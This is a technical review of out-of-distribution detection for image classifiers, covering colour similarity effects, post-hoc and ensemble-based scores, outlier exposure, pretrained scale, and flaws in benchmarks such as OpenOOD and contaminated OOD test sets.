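Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether OOD detectors find an unfamiliar object more easily when its colour resembles the part of the image that matters for the classifier's task. They were looking for an effect similar to one in a well-known psychology experiment, in which people counting the passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

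Anthony and colleagues ran their main experiments on photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, a public collection. They trained networks to classify lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and used photographs with ink or charts as the OOD inputs. These are covariate shifts, since a pen mark beside a lesion does not change the diagnosis. They still want a detector to flag these photographs, because accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on those with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

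The researchers labelled the colours in 11,355 images and counted a colour as similar if it was close enough to the average colour of a lesion. Red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. For the charts, red, orange and yellow were similar, and blue, green, grey and black were dissimilar. They tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings across three image datasets and three network architectures. The table gives the AUROC of several post-hoc scores on the skin photographs, averaged over 25 training runs of a ResNet-18.

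| Score | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| ReAct | 64.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |

Averaged over ink and charts, AUROC was 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones among the 17 feature-based methods, and 1.5 points lower among the 13 methods that Anthony and colleagues classed as confidence-based. (They put ViM in the second group because it uses the output layer.) These drops are surprising if we expect detection to get easier as an input looks less like the training data. The smaller drop does not make confidence-based scores the better choice, because nearest neighbours lost about 16 points on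 ink and still did slightly better on the dissimilar colours than softmax confidence. Some scores drop little because they detect few of the marks in any colour.

The ink experiment also had only 22 photographs that contained red ink and no other colour, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. Repeating the training 25 times reduces the effect of random differences between networks, but not the effect of having so few red-ink photographs. The chart experiment used 947 photographs with similar colours and 1,186 with dissimilar ones. Averaging the published figures for the 17 feature-based methods gives a drop of about 12 points for ink but only 2 points for charts.

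Anthony and colleagues obtained better evidence that colour itself is responsible by editing the images. They recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black while preserving their texture, which lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Recolouring the other charts to match the lesions raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. These changes are small, but the charts were otherwise the same, so differences between the photographs cannot explain them.

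In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% in AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better, by 4.3%. This reversal is strong evidence that detection depends on how closely the squares resemble the region relevant to the task, not simply on bright objects being easier to see.

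Anthony and colleagues suggest that the weighting in scores such as the Mahalanobis distance explains the effect. In the skin classifier's features, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours also tended to have high variance in the training data (a rank correlation of 0.47). Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of high-variance directions, as in the example with standard deviations of 10 and 1, so a large change of colour can add very little to the score.

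They tested this explanation by removing the five directions most sensitive to colour before computing the scores. They chose the directions using the colour charts and tested the result on ink. The difference between similar and dissimilar colours shrank for several feature-based scores, but not all. This supports the explanation for those scores, but they again needed examples of OOD images to choose the directions. Varying the colours of the training images was less dependable, reducing the difference for some scores and increasing it for others. The stronger version also lowered accuracy on familiar photographs by 5.5 points.

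Results for feature-based scores also depend on which layer supplies the features. With some layers of the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black. For each type of mark, Anthony and colleagues reported results from the layer and settings with the highest average AUROC. A designer who does not know which marks will appear cannot choose this way, so the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic.

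### The case for post-hoc scores

Logit scores need almost no extra computation. A ResNet-50 performs about four billion multiplications to classify one photograph, and the energy score adds little more than a sum of 1,000 exponentials. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the energy score works with an existing network and needs no tuning, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes it as having no settings to choose. Feature scores are less convenient because they require a choice of layer. Anthony and colleagues had 66 options for the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-18. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as maximum softmax probability remain highly competitive despite the many later methods.

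These scores also tend to work better on inputs that plainly differ from the training data. With energy, the network tested by Liu and colleagues accepted only 8.3% of cropped pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts that covered 10% or more of a photograph because detectors found them almost perfectly, whatever their colour. The advantage is smaller on ImageNet. In tests by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with softmax confidence accepted 66.2% of texture images and 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images. Energy also does not remove the problem of high confidence far from the data. In the earlier two-class example with logits x and −x, negative energy rises from 1.13 at x = 1 to 5.00 at x = 5, so the more distant input looks more familiar.

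A different defence is that many operators care more about whether the classifier's answer is wrong than about where the input came from. On this view, rejecting a blurred photograph of a dog is a success if the classifier would have called it a cat, even though an OOD benchmark would count the rejection as a false alarm. This fits the result by Franc and colleagues that the best rule for rejecting inputs depends partly on the classifier's expected error. It is also a reasonable reply to the complaint that softmax confidence rejects ambiguous ID images, although a picture with two objects may have two acceptable labels and need not be rejected. The defence does not help with new classes, because the classifier mislabels every such input that the detector accepts.

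There is little direct evidence on how well these scores catch errors, and it is not very encouraging. Across ink colours, Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) between the classifier's loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC, so the marks that reduced accuracy most were not reliably the easiest to detect. For materials, *MOOD* uses detectors' scores to decide which predictions to withhold, and compares the results with withholding at random and with an oracle's choices. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, and missed most of the unreliable predictions.

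## Experiments on training models to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Post-hoc scores can use only what a network has learned from ordinary training. For example, the features of the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks barely separated dogs from cats. Designers can change the training instead. They can train several models and compare their answers, train on examples of outliers, add a class for outliers, or start from a larger network pretrained on more varied data.

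### Disagreement between models

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks with the same architecture and training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that only the random seeds differ, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions of many networks drawn from a probability distribution over the weights.

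Both methods let us split the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. The entropy H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. It is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. For M models with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average prediction p̄,

H(p̄) = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M + I.

The left-hand side is the *predictive entropy*, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the models' average entropy, which estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, the noise in the labels. The second term, I, is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty, which exists because there is too little data to determine which model is right.

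Suppose two cat-and-dog classifiers, A and B, receive four photographs.

| Photograph | A's probability of cat | B's probability of cat | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Blurred animal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First aeroplane | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Second aeroplane | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

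Mutual information separates the first aeroplane from the blurred animal, which predictive entropy cannot do. It fails on the second aeroplane because both models respond to the same cat-like features. An ensemble therefore helps only if models trained from different seeds give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the models often give similar answers when they are graph neural networks, which process linked data such as road systems. The models in an ensemble agreed even under covariate shift, when their errors grew.

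Rare in-distribution inputs can also cause disagreement. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) proposes epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score because it should fall as the number of similar training images rises. By the same reasoning, a LaPerm, which is a rare breed of cat, should receive a high score even though cats are in-distribution.

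### What happens as training data grow

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, not about where an input came from. They argue that with unlimited ID data, the distribution over weights would shrink to a single setting, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though OOD inputs would still exist.

To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a *Laplace approximation*, which represents uncertainty about the weights as a bell curve around the best-fitting values. As they added training data, the bell curve narrowed and detection worsened towards the level of a single ordinary model.

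The argument does not hold for every input, however. We can return to the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and give each weight a standard normal prior. Suppose the n training examples all have x₁ equal to 1 or −1 and x₂ equal to 0, and their outputs include noise with variance 1. The epistemic variance of a new prediction is then

x₁² / (1 + n) + x₂².

For an input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, the variance falls from 9 with no data to 0.09 with 99 examples. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, it stays at 9 however many examples we add, because none of them constrains w₂. If x₂ varied slightly in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second variance would also shrink, but the same reduction would take 100 times as many examples. Features from a real network probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so the argument is more convincing for a final layer fitted to fixed features, as in the experiment.

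Detection doesn't necessarily get worse when epistemic uncertainty shrinks everywhere. With many examples, the variance in this model is roughly the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data divided by n. Dividing every score by n leaves the ranking unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. A decline is easier to explain for scores that use the averaged prediction, such as the softmax confidence that Li and colleagues plotted, because the average becomes the prediction of a single model as the models' predictions converge.

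When the training data don't determine a weight, its uncertainty comes from the designer's choices. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) emphasises that the prior over weights strongly affects detection. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a bell-shaped prior does little to guarantee meaningful uncertainty away from the training data. Ensembles have a similar problem. At x₂ = 3, the members disagree if training leaves each member's w₂ at its random starting value, but agree exactly if weight decay has brought w₂ to zero in all of them.

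In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested whole networks rather than final layers. They trained Bayesian neural networks on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits and drew 500 networks from each distribution. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information.

| OOD images | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
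|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 81.6% | 84.0% | 93.8% |
| Characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot) | 93.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 86.1% | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| Printed letters (NotMNIST) | 85.2% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

More data improved detection on all four collections, perhaps because the networks came to agree on digits faster than on other images. The result shows that epistemic uncertainty can become more useful as data are added, at least at first. It does not refute a claim about unlimited data, since 5,000 examples is a small training set.

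Mutual information worked less well in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiments. With 5,000 training photographs, its AUROC for detecting textures was only 56.4%, compared with 96.9% for predictive entropy. An ordinary network reached 95.9% using the entropy of its softmax probabilities, so averaging over the Bayesian networks added about one percentage point. The prior came from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have kept the sampled networks too similar for their predictions to differ much.

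### Ensembles and distance-aware networks compared

A *distance-aware* network is designed to become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. One example, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with distance from the training features. This works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, so SNGP limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances. Many image networks use residual layers, which compute x + g(x). If g's outputs for any two inputs are at most half as far apart as the inputs, the layer's outputs are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart as the inputs, so the layer cannot map two different inputs to the same point.

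The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. Distance between images is also a poor measure of how much their content differs, because a small change in lighting can alter more pixel values than replacing one animal with another.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared SNGP with ensembles and Bayesian methods in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. The comparison included *dropout*, which varies a model's predictions by switching off random units. The table gives the AUROC of each method's epistemic uncertainty, averaged over three runs. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD collections for ImageNet.

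| Method | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | ImageNet, SSB-hard | ImageNet, NINCO | ImageNet, Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.1% | 94.8% | 71.7% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| Laplace approximation | 86.8% | 92.2% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Dropout | 83.8% | 89.8% | 70.7% | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| Bayesian network | 82.8% | 83.6% | 69.2% | 80.3% | 77.4% |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 68.3% | 82.2% | 75.2% |

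Deep ensembles did better than SNGP on all nine outside collections in the benchmark, including four that are not in the table. They were not always the best method, and their AUROC on SSB-hard was only 71.7%. They also take a lot of compute, because designers have to train every member. Where compute is limited, Hofman and colleagues recommend deep deterministic uncertainty, which needs only one network with minor changes.

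The results also depend on how researchers measure disagreement. Hofman and colleagues tried a measure that is zero whenever all members choose the same most likely class, however different their probabilities. On CIFAR-100 images, this lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 90.1% to 79.9% and SNGP's from 84.7% to 56.3%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found that mutual information was the most reliable of three measures when CIFAR-10 was the ID set, but warns that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which used corrupted ImageNet photographs as OOD inputs, the best detectors often did not measure disagreement.

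### Outlier exposure

*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains a classifier to be unsure about a chosen set of outliers. For K classes, the loss is

average over ID examples of [−log p(y | x)] + α × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)].

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by α, is smallest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an image of an aeroplane probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the image adds 1.52 to the second average (using natural logarithms), while an even split adds 0.69. ACET, described earlier, uses noise images in a similar way.

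Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The outliers were photographs of other objects from TIN-597, and α was 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the semantic shifts they tested, including CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenery. It did not help with MNIST digits, probably because they look so unlike the outlier photographs.

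The same training made the classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and on two other collections that contain the same kinds of object. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on these covariate shifts by over 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly.

Training towards equal probabilities lowers confidence, which alone does not cause errors, but it also shrinks the differences between logits, so a small disturbance can change which class comes first. The choice of outliers may have made the damage worse. TIN-597 and parts of the two other collections consist of ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to be unsure about anything that looks like a resized ImageNet photograph. That would not explain the errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The experiment used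 one architecture and one set of outliers, so the size of the accuracy loss may not carry over to other systems. Designers should still check for it before they use outlier exposure.

### An added "other" class

Outlier exposure gives a blurred animal and an aeroplane the same target, an even split between cat and dog. Adding a third class, "other", removes this ambiguity. The probabilities for cat, dog and other can then be 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the blurred animal, and 0, 0 and 1 for the aeroplane.

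With equal numbers of ID examples and outliers in training, the ideal probability of "other" is

p(other | x) = p(x | training outliers) / [p(x | training outliers) + p(x | ID)].

Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by the Neyman–Pearson likelihood ratio, so it is the best possible test for the *training* outliers. It may be useless for other outliers. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best test for outliers centred on 2 missed almost all of those centred on −2.

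Li and colleagues observed a similar pattern in photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and tested it on the remaining 96 classes of CIFAR-100. They used a language model's representations of the class names to measure how similar each test class was to the training classes. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but it did not reliably recognise hamsters and mice as "other", since they are closer to porcupines.

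The experiment used only two classes of outliers, far fewer than a designer normally would, so it is better evidence of where the method fails than of how often. More varied outliers should cover more cases. Li and colleagues accept that an "other" class can work if its examples represent the inputs the model will receive, but they consider this unrealistic for tasks such as driving, where the unfamiliar object is different each time.

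### Synthesised outliers

Generative models can supply outliers that nobody has collected. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use them to propose names for unfamiliar classes, in a method called MM-OOD. CLIP then compares each photograph with the names of both the known and the proposed classes, without further training. The OOD score is

largest probability of a known class − 0.25 × largest probability of a proposed class.

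If a photograph of an aeroplane has a probability of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.6 for the proposed class "aeroplane", its score is 0.05. A photograph of a cat with a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.05 for the most likely proposed class scores about 0.69.

For near-OOD inputs in MM-OOD, Xu, Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, a representative photograph of each known class and prompted it for names of similar classes. This worked poorly for far-OOD inputs because the photographs kept the generated names too close to the known classes. For those inputs, they started with broad categories and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of something unlike them. LLaVA generated names farther from the known classes when they gave it this picture instead of the photographs.

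They tested the far-OOD version with four ID collections, each paired with photographs of nature, scenes, places and textures. The table gives the average share of OOD photographs wrongly accepted as ID (FPR95). EOE is an earlier method that generates class names from text alone.

| ID collection | MM-OOD | EOE | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 3.94% | 3.82% | 3.86% |
| Cars | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.38% |
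| Food | 1.12% | 2.22% | 1.93% |
| Pets | 0.55% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Average | 1.43% | 1.65% | 1.59% |

MM-OOD had the best average, but only because of the food photographs. Without them, its average would be 1.54%, slightly worse than the averages of the other two methods. All three methods made few errors, so these tests could show little benefit from synthesised outliers. Like the examples in an "other" class, proposed names help only when they resemble the inputs that arrive.

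### Larger pretrained representations

A network pretrained on varied images may learn features that a narrow classification task would not require. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether larger networks of this kind make detection easier. They used DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without labels, and left its weights unchanged. They trained two detectors using only the networks' features for unlabelled in-distribution images.

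One detector used the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean for all the ID images, rather than a separate mean for each class. The other, ReSCOPED, fits a small diffusion model to the features, uses it to measure how sharply the density changes around an input, and flags inputs with unusual values. The table gives AUROC with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID set.

| DINOv3 network | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
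|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Base | 79.5% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| Large | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Both detectors improved greatly with network size, and the gap between their averages fell from 9.3 points to 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 86.4% to 97.0% against CIFAR-100 but fell slightly against house numbers, from 99.7% to 98.3%, so a larger network is not better for every OOD source.

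Li and colleagues were less optimistic about scale. They compared twelve networks. The largest, ViT-G/14 from DINOv2, the previous generation of DINO networks, was pretrained on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, separation improved slowly as the networks grew, and the linear oracle's error was still over 5% with the largest. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle for every network.

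The two findings are compatible. Barkley and colleagues' best results for the large network leave errors (100% minus AUROC) of 13.5% on SSB-hard and 9.0% on NINCO, both well above 5%. The studies used different ID classes, OOD collections and networks, so we cannot compare their figures directly, but in both studies detection improves with scale and errors remain.

They differ more on whether the choice of detector still matters. Barkley and colleagues conclude that it matters less as networks grow, whereas Li and colleagues found that selecting the right feature directions would still recover much of the remaining gap to the oracle. Both can be true, because Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors, neither with access to OOD examples, and those detectors could overlook the same useful directions.

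Some of the benefit of scale may come from pretraining on the classes that are meant to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues also tested 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. Among the most accurate networks, however, some that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, detected ImageNet-OOD much better than others with nearly the same accuracy. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already trained on the classes used to test them. Such pretraining is useful for a system that will receive images of common objects from outside its task. Scale may help much less with inputs that are rare in any large collection of images, such as pictures from a new scientific instrument.

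## Benchmark comparisons and what their scores are worth

A benchmark fixes the datasets and metrics so that researchers can compare detectors. An AUROC of 88% is better than one of 85% only if both detectors were tested on the same images, with the same classifier and the same rules for choosing settings. Even then, the ranking may not hold for other inputs, and neither score gives the share of a detector's flags that will be correct in use.

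### How OpenOOD is built

OpenOOD v1.5 starts from an ID dataset and a classifier for it. For ImageNet, it leaves the 1.2 million training images unchanged so that anyone can test an existing network, and divides the 50,000 official validation images into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for choosing settings. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard (49,000 images in 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 images). The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs. After a detector scores the ID test images and each OOD collection, the benchmark computes AUROC and FPR95 for each collection, then averages the results.

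Many detectors have a setting to tune, such as k in the nearest-neighbour score. Several earlier studies tuned these settings on the test images, which makes the results too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide separate OOD validation images, which share no classes with the OOD test images. For ImageNet, these are 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to methods that train on outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. After testing nearly 40 methods, they found none that was best on every dataset.

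### Near-OOD and far-OOD results under one protocol

Lee and Kang (*Dataset identity, not novelty*, 2026) ran 11 detectors on OpenOOD's collections, using 11 networks trained on ImageNet and 6 architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives average AUROC and then FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images accepted. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to unit length. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, compares an input's distance from the nearest class mean with how much its distances from all the class means vary.

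| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.2% / 73.2% | 85.2% / 53.6% | 78.1% / 78.9% | 75.0% / 83.6% |
| Energy | 71.8% / 73.4% | 78.5% / 56.7% | 78.5% / 78.2% | 77.0% / 81.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% / 76.9% | 89.7% / 44.4% | 78.0% / 79.2% | 80.1% / 74.2% |
| ViM | 76.9% / 72.7% | 91.2% / 38.4% | 75.4% / 84.4% | 81.3% / 71.0% |
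| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% / 64.0% | 92.3% / 34.4% | 75.4% / 82.3% | 81.2% / 68.9% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% / 60.4% | 93.8% / 29.5% | 76.5% / 80.5% | 82.8% / 68.9% |

Near-OOD detection remains poor. The best score for ImageNet accepts 60% of the near-OOD images, and every score for CIFAR-100 accepts more than three-quarters of them. For CIFAR-100, softmax confidence and energy did worse on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD ones, even though the far-OOD images are plainly different from the training data.

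The averages also hide large differences between networks. For ImageNet, energy's AUROC ranged from 52.5% on one network to 90.4% on another. VarRatio leads nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 by 1.4 points when all six OOD collections count equally, but the lead would be 0.7 points if the near and far groups counted equally instead. Nearest neighbours and ViM had some advantage, because Lee and Kang chose the settings that gave them the best results on the test images.

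### Rankings that change with the network and the data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared three detection methods, softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Each method's developers had reported that it beat earlier ones, but none was consistently better than the others across the 16 pairs. Their ranking could also change when training data were scarce.

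A detector's score can depend as much on the network as on the datasets. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested twelve detectors on three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH removes most of an input's activations, rescales the rest and computes the energy score, while SCALE rescales the activations without removing any. Pasarkar and Dieng's own detector, the Vendi Novelty Score, measures how much an input would add to the diversity of the training features. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five OpenOOD collections.

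| Network | Softmax confidence | ASH | SCALE | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0% | 52.2% | 68.6% | 87.5% |
| Swin-T | 82.5% | 45.4% | 71.1% | 88.8% |

A test on ResNet-50 alone would favor ASH over softmax confidence, but on Swin-T, switching to ASH lowers AUROC from 82.5% to 45.4%, which is worse than random scoring. Pasarkar and Dieng point out that the argument for SCALE assumes higher average activations for ID inputs than for OOD ones, which need not be true of transformers. Architecture is not the whole explanation, because ASH also did worse than softmax confidence on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, scoring 77.4% against 89.8%.

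Some of ASH's failure may come from its settings. Pasarkar and Dieng chose settings for most methods by testing them on images of random noise, and they acknowledge that noise may not represent the inputs a system receives. Softmax confidence has no settings, so a poor choice could not harm it. But a designer without examples of future OOD inputs has the same difficulty choosing settings.

Detectors based on CLIP show the same instability. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that nine such detectors all scored between 90% and 95% on the usual far-OOD collections, too close together for a useful comparison. They built a harder test by dividing ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half and placing closely related ones in different halves, so that the Dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees,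 another dog, is OOD. Because both halves come from the same collection, a detector cannot succeed by relying on differences in photographic style.

NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of unfamiliar classes from a few ID images, had the highest AUROC on this test, 81.0%, but the lowest on photographs from wildlife cameras, 57.6%. NegLabel, which adds a list of unrelated class names, ranked near the bottom on this test but had the highest AUROC on the wildlife photographs, 78.7%. No detector exceeded 57% on satellite images of buildings and land use.

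Better classification did not ensure better detection of out-of-distribution inputs. A few labelled wildlife photographs per class raised CLIP's accuracy on familiar animals from 7.6% to as much as 45.4%. The detector that reached 45.4% had an AUROC of 65.5%, while a simple score that used no labelled photographs had 76.4%.

### In-distribution objects in OOD test sets

Test images can also be wrongly labelled as OOD. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the main OOD collections for ImageNet and counted those that contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

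| OOD collection | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole classes. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". Others are incidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. Checking the class names would catch the first kind but not the second.

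This limits the scores a detector can get on SSB-hard. Suppose a detector separates truly OOD images perfectly and treats the other 41.6%, which contain ID objects, like ordinary ImageNet photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of that 41.6%, so the measured FPR95 is 39.5% when it should be zero. The AUROC is 58.4% + 41.6%/2 = 79.2%. A detector can score higher only by ranking some pictures that contain ID objects as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the object is small or partly hidden.

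The errors can also penalise a better classifier. In one photograph, a vision transformer correctly and confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road. The benchmark counted this as a miss but credited a ResNet-50 with a detection because it recognised nothing and had low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with ID objects from their sample of Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contaminated images had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

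NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a test set designed to exclude in-distribution (ID) objects. It covers 64 classes, and all its images were inspected by hand to remove any that contained an ID object or were ambiguous. On this set, many of the eleven detection methods tested still had trouble consistently outperforming softmax confidence. Many detectors, including some that did well on natural photographs, also failed on simple synthetic images of the kind a broken camera might produce.

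NINCO is clean but small, and its classes were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so its scores do not estimate performance on a random unfamiliar object. ImageNet-OOD, used in several of the earlier experiments, was also checked by hand and is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). SSB-hard nevertheless remains one of the two near-OOD collections for ImageNet in OpenOOD, and both 2026 comparisons above include it.

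### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Researchers who fit a detector on images from an OOD collection usually test it on other images from the same collection. This shows that the detector has not memorised individual images, but it may have learned to recognise the collection, even if the images are clean.

Lee and Kang measured the difference with two protocols. They split the ID images and each OOD collection in half. In the *within* protocol, they fitted a detector on one half of the ID images and one half of a collection, such as Textures, and tested it on the other halves. In the *hold-out* protocol, they tested on the same images but fitted the detector on halves of the other OOD collections. The hold-out protocol is closer to real use, where unfamiliar inputs come from a source that nobody had when fitting the detector.

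The comparison is between several fitted detectors and VarRatio, which uses no OOD data. The linear detector below assigns one weight to each feature of the classifier. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant, chosen on validation data | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
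| Linear detector | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting the linear detector seemed to add 9.8 points, but the gain fell to 2.5 points when the detector was tested on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1. The difference is even clearer at a fixed threshold. The ImageNet detector accepted 5.0% of OOD images under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol, while the CIFAR-100 detector accepted 26.2% and 79.8%.

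A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that two features each have a standard deviation of 1 for every kind of image, and that ID images are centred on zero. Texture images are centred 3 units away in one direction, and the other OOD images are shifted in a direction 60 degrees from it. A linear detector fitted on textures measures distance along the first direction, where the two centres are 3 units apart, and has an AUROC of 98.3%. One fitted on the other images measures along the second, where the texture images are only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 units away on average. Its AUROC on textures is 85.6%. In general, the loss of separation is

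‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance between the tested OOD collection and the ID data, in units of standard deviation, and θ is the angle between its direction and that of the other collections. Across 274 combinations of network and input to the detector, this formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

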